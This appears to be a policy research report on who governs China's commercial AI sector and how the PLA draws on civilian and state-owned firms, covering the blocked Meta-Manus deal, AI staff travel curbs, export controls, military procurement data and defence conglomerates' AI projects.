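The best-documented case is Manus, an AI agent developer with a Chinese founding team, which had moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. The commerce ministry announced an assessment on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). On 27 April the NDRC's review office prohibited the acquisition. Manus executives reportedly could not leave China freely during the review (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026). In August Manus said it would return to operating independently (Zhang Jie,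 *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, in the state newspaper China Daily, 2026).

Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that China's block on Meta's purchase of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in the country's AI sector under the current rules, which date from 2021. Zhou infers that officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to an American rival, and about Manus's apparent attempt to escape Chinese regulation by moving. None of these concerns is specifically military, but they are Zhou's guesses, because the NDRC announced the ban in a single line (ABC News, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). The review rules also cover investments in defence industries and near military facilities. Officials presumably consult the army about at least some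 of those, and they could have consulted it about Manus too.

The travel limits are the most intrusive measure and the hardest to attribute. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by May 2026 some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad. China had long restricted academics and managers of state companies in this way, but Fortune (2026) describes the extension to private AI firms as new. Officials choose people for their strategic value rather than their seniority or employer, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*.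 In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some of the restricted staff, according to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site that also relied on Bloomberg.

These reports refer only to "government agencies" or "relevant authorities", so it is unclear who keeps the list. New State Council rules, in force since 15 September 2026, let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control rules in a way that could endanger China's technological security. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, names the commerce ministry as one of the agencies that can order such a ban. But the list existed months before these rules took effect. It could be kept by security officials, economic officials or a group that includes the army. Of all the recent interventions, this one leaves the most room for a hidden military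 role.

Civilian agencies also decided which foreign chips companies could buy. In July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

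The case most likely to reveal a role for the army arose in September 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused seven Chinese companies of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude to collect its answers. Some of the requests contained information about military facilities, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating two of the companies. CAC officials visited their offices and questioned executives and staff, and the government feared that military, police and company data had reached the Americans, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

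The CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, but Stan points out that it was not the focus. This suggests that the leaked data worried the regulator more than the copying. By 22 September the CAC had not decided on a penalty. The visible investigator was a civilian agency, even though military information was at stake. The army may have separately investigated who typed that information into a commercial chatbot, but such an inquiry would concern its own personnel and would probably stay secret.

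On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but companies that install models abroad would face controls if those models contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Some registration requirements took effect immediately. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most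 advanced models, including unreleased ones.

China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, as well as of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Two civilian ministries wrote the draft, but they would need another body, most obviously the army or the defence industry's regulator, to tell them which agents serve national defence. If the army did this, it would gain a small formal say over what AI companies can sell abroad, at least for companies that also supply the military.

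### Is civilian control real?

The argument that civilian control is real is mostly about capacity. Civilian agencies have the registration system, the test standards, the inspectors and much of the money. Companies also depend on them for access to the Chinese market, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can revoke. The army would have to build a similar organisation, or take over the existing one, before it could supervise dozens of AI developers. The interventions are consistent with this argument because each civilian body acted within its usual responsibilities, with the National Development and Reform Commission handling investment, the CAC data and the commerce ministry exports.

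China's AI rules hardly touch the army's own AI, so the army has little reason to ask for a part in writing them. Its absence from the rules is therefore weaker evidence of civilian control than it would be if they covered the army. It shows that civilians regulate the AI companies but do not regulate how the army uses the companies' products.

The argument that civilian control is thin starts from Xi's authority over the civilian bodies. Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the Party even where a state ministry issues the rules. The CAC serves a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Xi also chairs the Party's economic commission, which oversees much of the NDRC's field. If he wanted a company to build something for the army, he could send the instruction through any of these bodies. The company would then receive the order from a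 civilian official, and the public record would look the same as it does now.

Secrecy makes the public record less reliable. The leadership never disclosed the NDRC's coordinating role, even though it is one of the most important facts about Chinese AI policy. If outsiders could miss that about an economic agency, they could easily miss a military representative on a working group. The CMC's rules and many of its programmes are even more secret.

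Yet weak civilian control would not amount to military control. Xi can overrule the CAC or the NDRC because he heads both hierarchies, but this does not give his generals the same power. Since January 2026 the CMC's only active members have been Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the discipline inspector, which leaves it few senior people to make AI policy. Military influence would more probably come from the technical staff below them, who could propose projects for Xi to approve. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that civilian agencies run the commercial side of Chinese AI from day to day, and that Xi personally can overrule them.

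Some routine documents would test this reading. A membership list for the Central Science and Technology Commission or the investment review mechanism would show whether the army has a seat, and the final export rules may show who certifies that a product serves national defence. The name of the office that approves researchers' travel would be even more useful. Procurement notices would help less, because they show what the army buys but not whether it can give orders to the seller.

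A dispute between the army and a company over the same chips would be the best evidence of who governs frontier AI. If the army got the chips over the NDRC's objections and without Xi's involvement, civilian control would be weak, to the army's benefit. If the two sides had to take the dispute to Xi, who allocates China's computing power, the army would be one more claimant on it, though one with good access to him.

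## Can the army draw on civilian AI through military-civil fusion?

China's leaders want the PLA to benefit from technology that civilian companies develop. Their main policy for this is military-civil fusion, which has given the army many new AI suppliers. But the army mostly gets China's best models by simply downloading them, because their developers publish them for anyone to download.

### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

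In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, both to support the economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Xi Jinping placed more emphasis on what civilians could do for the army. He made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Politburo created a commission to run it. Xi heads the commission, which has 26 senior members from the Politburo Standing Committee, the State Council and the CMC, according to *Role of Military Civil Fusion* (2025).

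In testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Kania (2023) described military-civil fusion as a reaction to technological innovation moving from states to companies, which meant that an army buying only from state arms makers would miss much of it.

The fusion commission is one of three science and technology bodies that Cheung (2025) describes in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, a report for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. A group under the CMC handles defence science, the fusion commission handles technology with both civilian and military uses, and the Central Science and Technology Commission handles mostly civilian projects of strategic importance. AI could fall under any of them. Cheung thinks military and defence industry leaders probably sit on the science commission, but could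 not confirm this.

Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear and the goals have not changed. One likely reason is that the label harms Chinese companies abroad, because US law lets the Pentagon blacklist companies that contribute to fusion. When the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba in June 2026, the company denied being part of any fusion strategy, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*.

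Xi has also adopted a broader idea, the "integrated national strategic system", which he first discussed publicly with military delegates to the legislature in 2023. While fusion mainly aims to bring civilian suppliers and the army closer together, the newer idea is to pool the country's most important economic, technological, military and security resources, whether they belong to central or provincial governments, state companies or private ones. Xi's priorities included more resilient defence supply chains, larger strategic reserves, shared infrastructure and support for the PLA's 2027 goals.

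AI and chips are obvious candidates for such a system. If it covered computing power, it could give the army a claim on civilian data centres. But Cheung found very little public information about how the system works. He expects the science commission to oversee its civilian side. There is no public sign that the army has gained a claim on civilian data centres.

### From a military need to a working product

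In practice, military-civil fusion involves AI companies mostly through purchasing. A military unit or laboratory that wants something like a drone simulator or a server that can run a particular language model publishes a notice on one of the army's procurement websites, and companies bid. Secrecy makes many notices vague. In November 2023, for example, a university won almost $700,000 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". A company without military contacts would learn little from that title about what the army needs.

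Companies that want weapons contracts or classified work usually also need a secrecy qualification, a quality certificate to military standards, a licence for items on a controlled list, and a place on the army's register of approved contractors. Selling ordinary commercial goods to the army involves fewer of these checks. Since 2017 the authorities have merged the quality check with the registration and shortened the list of items that need a licence. The secrecy rules still restrict foreign ownership, which is a problem for technology companies that raised money abroad. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, says it holds no military certification or licence, according to ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

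The unit then picks a winner and usually publishes the result. First contracts are often small, but they can lead to invitation-only work with higher profit margins. Registered military suppliers also get subsidies and a better reputation. Small firms with specialised technology that the state designates "little giants" can receive grants, tax relief and priority in government purchasing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*.

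Finally, the winner adapts a civilian product. With a language model, this can mean installing it on servers without internet access, connecting it to the unit's documents and training it further on military examples. If the model is open-weight, the winner can do this without the developer's involvement or knowledge.

Military-civil fusion can reach even a company that has pledged not to weaponise its robots. The robot maker Unitree signed such a pledge with five other companies in 2022, but the PLA has since used armed versions of its robot dogs in drills. Unitree says third parties made all the military modifications. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, an essay for War on the Rocks, thinks this is more or less true. Sun says the Party brought the army to Unitree without a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent.

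The process works much less well for major weapons. For most, only the state-owned defence groups could compete, and the army usually negotiated with a single supplier. An exception is the TB-001, a combat drone that the private-sector newcomer Sichuan Tengden sold to the Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied a complete military system. But Tengden had connections that few AI start-ups have. Its founder had been deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company.

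### Who wins the AI contracts?

The best evidence on this market is a study by McFaul and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find them, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition of AI includes language and vision models, drones, virtual reality, logistics systems and data processing.

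3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where they could, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, which were companies that reported state ownership; research institutions, which were mostly universities and institutes; and "nontraditional vendors", which were companies that reported no state ownership.

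| Class of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Total recorded value | Average recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

*The numbers of state-owned suppliers and their contracts are calculated from the study's other figures.*

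Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers and won almost half of the contracts awarded to these suppliers, but they received only about a quarter of the recorded money. State-owned companies won much larger contracts. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, and 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

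Most of the vendors are young and small. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and nearly all the companies with less than $10 million in registered capital were nontraditional vendors. Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University.

McFaul and colleagues think the results challenge the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, and state-owned companies won 63 percent. This is fairly weak evidence, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids. Companies also choose which contracts to bid for, so a small vendor could often win simulator contracts and still have no chance of winning a missile programme.

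Some companies classed as nontraditional vendors also have links to the state. Tengden has government investors. iFlytek Digital's former parent company, iFlytek, helped build the state's surveillance systems. iFlytek gave up its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

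### What the published contracts leave out

The sample contains no classified contracts, which probably include much of the most important work. More than a quarter of the notices give no price, and a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023 is missing. The recorded contracts total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The study therefore cannot show what share of the PLA's AI comes from civilian companies. An award notice also doesn't show whether the supplier delivered a product that worked.

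From May to December, the months that can be compared, the number of notices rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The study gives the increase as 16 percent. The army may have bought more AI or published more of what it bought.

The study is least informative about frontier AI. Only five of the 331 suppliers with a known location were headquartered in Zhejiang, the home province of both Alibaba and DeepSeek. The sample also ends just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. Since then, many units have asked for its models by name, but they can get those models without buying anything from DeepSeek.

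### Do DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu work for the army?

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. A spokesperson repeated this on the record in October, according to The Jerusalem Post. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, and that it had provided services to military research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

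Reuters itself found DeepSeek's models in about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The official's count may differ because it included the wider defence industry. Neither count shows that DeepSeek sold anything, because a tender can name a model that the winning bidder will download for free. The claim about services to research institutions would matter much more if true. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek's support went "above and beyond open-source access", but the US government has not published evidence for this. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military uses of its AI, according to DroneXL (2025).

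The allegations against Alibaba are more dramatic, but the public evidence is thinner. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba helped the PLA with operations against American targets and gave it customer data. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called the report "completely false", according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo did not identify the targets.

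The Pentagon gave much weaker reasons when it added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, citing the company's affiliation with the industry ministry and with the agency that manages state-owned assets. Alibaba sued, denying any relationship with the assets agency and arguing that "a regulator is not an affiliate". That argument is reasonable, since every technology company in China has to deal with the industry ministry, but an American judge rejected a similar challenge by the drone maker DJI in 2025. In October 2026 a judge ordered the government to stop enforcing a rule against Pentagon contractors that lobby for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). That order concerns lobbying, so it is little evidence of whether Alibaba helps the PLA.

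The most suggestive case is Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include cyber espionage. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, and did not report what the visitors discussed, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

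A cyber unit has an obvious interest in Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can independently build complete tools for exploiting software flaws. But the unit could have downloaded that model without visiting the company. If the visits were about AI, the visitors may have wanted something that a download doesn't provide, such as technical help, an unreleased model or a say in how Zhipu trains the next one. Any of these would bring the army closer to shaping frontier AI than what the procurement notices describe. The visits could also have been about something more ordinary, such as the security of Zhipu's own network.

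The companies' denials are weak evidence, because a company that did classified work for the PLA could not admit it and would also have commercial reasons to deny it. But the allegations come from a government that is competing with China, and much of the evidence behind them is secret.

### No contract needed

Most Chinese AI developers publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips for research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It needed a supplier for the chips but could get the models for free.

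American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS, Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. If Airbnb can run Qwen without Alibaba's help, the PLA can too.

### Is every Chinese company an arm of the military?

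Some American politicians treat Chinese AI companies as extensions of the state. The chairmen of the two House committees write that the developers of these models "answer to Beijing". This is partly true. Leading developers lose a lot of money and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, so they would find it hard to refuse a serious request from the government, which also has legal powers to demand help.

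But this leverage belongs to the government and the Party, and the army would usually have to go through them to use it. The state attracts suppliers with grants, tax relief and promises of future contracts, which it would not need if every company already worked for the military. Thousands of organisations bid for the army's AI contracts because they expect to benefit.

A military's use of a company's products is also poor evidence that the company works for it. Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the chairman of the House China committee has accused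 Nvidia of helping DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used. This doesn't make any of these American companies an arm of the PLA. The claim about Chinese companies works better as a warning about what the state could demand from them than as a description of what they do now.

### Is fusion mostly a slogan?

The opposite view is that fusion has changed little. State-owned groups still get most of the money and the contracts for major weapons, officials have grown quieter about the policy, and outsiders know little about its successor. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused even the growth in new suppliers. Of the nontraditional vendors in the CSET study, 73 were founded from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion, but those were also good years for Chinese technology start-ups in general.

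Still, 243 companies with no reported state ownership each won at least two military AI contracts in two years. Private companies used to face barriers they often could not overcome, but one has now sold the Rocket Force a combat drone. Fusion is therefore a real effort to widen the army's choice of suppliers, but it looks much weaker as a way to direct the companies that build frontier AI.

### What fusion gives the army

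Fusion helps the PLA use civilian AI by providing the websites, contracts and small companies that turn a general model into a military product. It also lets the army shape those products, because a drone-software company with little capital and a narrow product range has good reason to build what a military customer wants.

The army has much less influence over frontier developers. The average contract for a nontraditional vendor is about $170,000, too little to persuade Alibaba to change how it trains Qwen. The Zhipu visits are the best public sign of a closer relationship, but they are ambiguous. Holding copies of open-weight models gives the army no lead over other states. McFaul and Bresnick know of no Chinese government body that develops models as capable as those of the leading companies.

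The PLA can download the best Chinese models only as long as developers keep publishing them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. If the best models became closed, the PLA would have to reach an agreement with the developer or ask Xi to order one. Closed models would also be more useful in a bid for dominance, because other countries could not download them.

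## What military AI do the state-owned defence conglomerates build?

Private companies win many of the PLA's AI contracts, but state-owned defence conglomerates build most of the aircraft, missiles, ships and command networks in which the PLA would use AI. Much of the conglomerates' own AI is specialised software that might steer a drone, sort radar signals or plan a missile's route. In the best-known case of a conglomerate using a general-purpose model, the arms maker NORINCO used one made by DeepSeek.

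### The groups and their owners

Six conglomerates matter most for military AI. The revenue figures below come from *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the annual ranking by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Group | Main military products | Likely uses of AI | Arms revenue, 2024 | Arms share of all revenue |
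|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) | Aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft, help for pilots | $20.3 billion | 25% |
| China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) | Radars, electronics, command systems | Combining sensor data, drone swarms | $18.9 billion | 34% |
| China North Industries Group (NORINCO) | Ground vehicles, artillery | Driverless vehicles | $14.0 billion | 23% |
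| China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) | Warships, submarines | Uncrewed vessels, sonar analysis | $12.3 billion | 25% |
| China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) | Satellites, launch vehicles, ballistic missiles | Analysis of satellite images | $10.2 billion | 30% |
| China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC) | Cruise missiles | Route planning, target recognition | Not in the ranking | Not in the ranking |

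These figures are uncertain because outsiders often have to estimate how much of a group's business is military. SIPRI puts AVIC's 2025 arms revenue at $21.3 billion, while the trade publication Defense News puts it at $32.2 billion. Either way, most of the groups' income is civilian. For example, CSSC builds merchant ships, and CETC controls Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance cameras.

On the civilian side, the central government owns the groups through the State Council's state-assets agency, which sets their profit targets and limits their total pay. The Party leadership chooses their heads, who hold vice-ministerial rank, on the advice of its personnel department. The industry ministry's defence regulator licenses and coordinates production.

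The CMC is the conglomerates' main customer, and military representatives in the factories check quality before the PLA accepts a delivery. This gives the PLA strong influence over what the conglomerates build, but the PLA cannot appoint a new chairman or set prices on its own. The State Council and the CMC jointly changed the pricing rules for military products in 2019.

The army has a stronger claim to AI built by the conglomerates than to AI built by private companies. If defence money paid for a CETC target-recognition program, the army can own it outright, though a program that recognises ships is far from a frontier model.

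### A DeepSeek vehicle

NORINCO unveiled a vehicle called the P60 in February 2025. According to the Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post, it runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Asia Times describes a DeepSeek-powered NORINCO vehicle called the CS/VP16B, which the company displayed at an international arms fair. The two names probably refer to the same vehicle or closely related versions.

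A driverless vehicle uses cameras and other sensors to detect the ground and obstacles. Software works out where the vehicle is, and a planning program picks a path and controls the steering and brakes, correcting them many times a second. If a language model took two seconds to answer, a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 28 metres in that time, so DeepSeek's model almost certainly doesn't do the steering. It might take a spoken order, such as to deliver ammunition and avoid the main road, and turn it into instructions for the planning program, or it might summarise what the sensors have found.

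NORINCO may not have developed the driving software either. Chongqing Landship, which sells autonomous-driving systems, published a white paper promoting DeepSeek for military use, and Asia Times's photograph of the vehicle came from a local government website in Chongqing. If Landship supplied the software, NORINCO mainly contributed the vehicle itself.

Landship also promises that DeepSeek can give commanders "accurate decision-making support", but it has an obvious interest in saying so. The display at the fair shows that the vehicle exists and that NORINCO thinks DeepSeek's name will help to sell it. The figure for its speed comes from its promoters. There is no known independent test of how the vehicle performs in mud or smoke, or when its satellite navigation is jammed.

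### Swarms and command systems

CETC has demonstrated more in public. In 2017 it flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, a record at the time. In 2020 one of its institutes released a video of drones launching from tubes on a truck and from a helicopter.

In a swarm of this kind, each drone regularly sends its position to its neighbours and adjusts its course to keep its distance and follow the group. An operator gives the whole group a task instead of flying each aircraft. If one drone crashes, the others can close the gap. CETC's demonstrations showed that it could launch many drones quickly and keep them in formation, but not that the drones could find a hidden target or keep working together while an enemy jammed their radio links.

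CETC's command systems are probably more important to the PLA than its drone swarms. These systems collect reports from radars, satellites and units, work out which reports refer to the same object, and put the results on a shared map. AI can help identify the objects and suggest which weapon to use against each. An error in a command system could affect a whole operation, whereas a fault in one drone might result in the loss of only that drone. Outsiders can see much less of the command systems than of the swarms, because they don't appear in parades and the PLA has little reason to publish their error rates.

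### Uncrewed aircraft

At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, trucks carried several types of uncrewed jet, including AVIC's GJ-11 stealth drone and others that appeared to be meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Outsiders can take the display as evidence that the designs exist, and perhaps that they are in production, but can learn almost nothing from it about the aircraft's software.

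There is better evidence for the GJ-11 drone family. The GJ-11 has entered service, and its naval version, the GJ-21, has taken off from and landed on the amphibious assault ship *Sichuan*, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), a Polish newspaper's report on China's arms industry. Landing on a moving deck is difficult, but it doesn't require recent AI. The US Navy's experimental X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 using precise navigation and conventional control software.

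AI would matter more if the GJ-11 drone had to choose a target or coordinate with a pilot after losing contact with its operators. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether it can do either. Experts told Euronews that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite the public displays (*‘AI is the key to global power status’*, 2026).

### Purges among the arms makers

The campaign that removed the army's weapons buyers also reached executives at the state-owned conglomerates that supplied them. Rzeczpospolita reports that Wu Yansheng and Liu Shiquan, the former heads of CASC and NORINCO, lost their seats in China's national political advisory body. The Party expelled Tan Ruisong, the former head of AVIC, in February 2025. Liu Weidong, a deputy head of the vehicle and ammunition maker CSGC, followed that summer. The authorities found He Wenzhong, a deputy head of CETC, guilty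 of taking bribes and benefits worth 289 million yuan (about $40.5 million).

The eight Chinese groups in SIPRI's ranking of the world's 100 largest arms companies earned $88.3 billion from arms in 2024, 10 percent less than in 2023, while the 100 companies together earned 5.9 percent more. NORINCO's arms revenue fell 31 percent, the steepest drop on the list. Scarazzato and colleagues link this to government reviews and delays of major contracts after NORINCO lost its chairman and the head of its military division. CASC's revenue fell 16 percent, largely because the government postponed military satellite and rocket projects after CASC's president was dismissed. Those delays could also affect AI, since satellites supply much of the data that a military model would analyse.

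The groups' combined arms revenue began to recover in 2025, rising 3.2 percent to $98 billion, according to *报告：中国军工企业营收在解放军反腐风暴后恢复增长* (2026), an account of SIPRI's latest ranking in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. AVIC grew 4.6 percent and CSSC 5.8 percent. AECC, which makes aircraft engines, was the only group whose revenue fell. The groups' combined growth was still slower than the 7.7 percent that Lopes da Silva (2026) reports for the whole ranking in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*.

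The two Chinese totals are not directly comparable, because a rise of 3.2 percent to $98 billion implies about $95 billion for 2024, well above the $88.3 billion SIPRI first published. The implied 2024 figures for AVIC, CSSC and AECC have hardly changed, so the difference must come from the other groups. SIPRI may have revised its estimates for them or included a different company. This makes the size of the 2024 fall less certain than the fact that revenue fell.

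A defence group can deliver as many weapons as before and still earn less if prices fall. Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose analysis Rzeczpospolita summarises, think that lower prices also reduced the groups' income. For years, the sole supplier of a major weapon usually charged its costs plus 5 percent. After the 2019 reform, the army used tenders and competitive negotiation more often. One NORINCO subsidiary blamed the new pricing system for its lower revenue.

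NORINCO's defence revenue fell 10 percent between 2021 and 2025 after inflation, and CASC's fell 14 percent, while AVIC's rose 18 percent. China's defence spending grew by about a third in real terms over five years, so a shrinking budget did not cause the declines. The purges explain the sudden drop in 2024 better than a price reform that had begun five years earlier. But they don't explain every difference between the groups, because AVIC's former head was also purged and its arms revenue fell only 1.3 percent that year.

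Xiao Liang, a SIPRI researcher, told Reuters that most of the large groups had replaced the managers they lost in the investigations. Liang still thinks advanced missiles could be delayed, because the purges hit the Rocket Force so hard. The investigations there have not ended. In August 2026 the PLA used its procurement website to ask suppliers, bidding agencies and military personnel to report, by the end of November, any suspected corruption in Rocket Force purchasing, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (2026).

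None of these figures is for AI alone. A delayed satellite shows up in CASC's revenue, but a cancelled software project might be too small to notice in CETC's.

### Could they train a frontier model?

The conglomerates have enough money to try training advanced AI. CETC's revenue in 2024 was $55.2 billion, so a billion-dollar training programme would cost less than 2 percent of its annual revenue. But CETC would also need people, chips and data.

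The conglomerates compete with companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba for the best AI engineers. State limits on pay make this harder, and secrecy rules can stop the conglomerates' researchers from publishing or travelling. The travel restrictions have become less of a disadvantage because staff at private AI companies also face limits on foreign travel. The conglomerates can also work with universities, which already do a lot of military AI research. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a summary of PLA tenders by the data company Datenna, credits Xi'an Jiaotong University with 82 of 114 bids in the category it calls intelligent combat.

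Chips are harder to obtain, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and has blacklisted many of the conglomerates' institutes. The conglomerates therefore depend on Chinese chips, smuggled ones or computing power that someone else owns. Datenna found no significant decrease in the PLA's purchasing of AI chips after the American controls of 2022. That suggests military buyers were still seeking about as many chips as before, but the tenders don't prove that the chips arrived. The restrictions are less of an obstacle to running a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training a frontier one.

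The groups' best asset is data that private laboratories lack, such as radar returns, sonar recordings and measurements from missile tests. This data is very useful for a model that has to distinguish a destroyer from a container ship. General-purpose models learn mainly from large amounts of text and computer code, and developers improve them by studying how people use them. CETC has no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so it lacks usage data on that scale.

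With enough chips and a direct order from Xi, one of the groups, most plausibly CETC, could probably build a serious AI laboratory. But it would take years to catch up, and adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper. NORINCO's choice of DeepSeek is consistent with this, and the other groups have the same incentive.

### Do the arms makers speed up military AI or slow it down?

The conglomerates have reason to lobby for more military AI, because a new generation of uncrewed aircraft or ships would bring them decades of orders. They also know more about the technology than most of the officers who approve the projects, and three former executives of NORINCO or CASC joined the Party's Politburo in 2022. If the conglomerates used these connections to exaggerate what AI can do, the PLA might buy autonomous weapons before they were reliable.

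But there is no good public evidence of such lobbying, and the way the army pays them has discouraged some kinds of AI. Under a contract that pays costs plus 5 percent, a $10 million aircraft earns its maker about $500,000 in profit, while a $200,000 software upgrade that greatly improves an old aircraft earns $10,000. A group paid this way has good reason to propose new aircraft with AI on board, but much less reason to keep improving the software. It also has little to fear from rivals if it is the only supplier.

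Corruption makes this worse, because a manager who can win a contract with a bribe doesn't need the better product. Transparency International rates the corruption risk in China's defence institutions as very high and describes procurement as secretive, with little scope for outside oversight. *Chinese defense firms saw mixed results, corruption fallout in 2023* (Nouwens, 2024) describes an industry under pressure both to innovate and to be loyal to the Party. The purges may reduce the bribery, but they have also given managers more reason to be cautious. A manager who worries about investigators may prefer a familiar radar to an experimental AI system that could fail and attract their attention.

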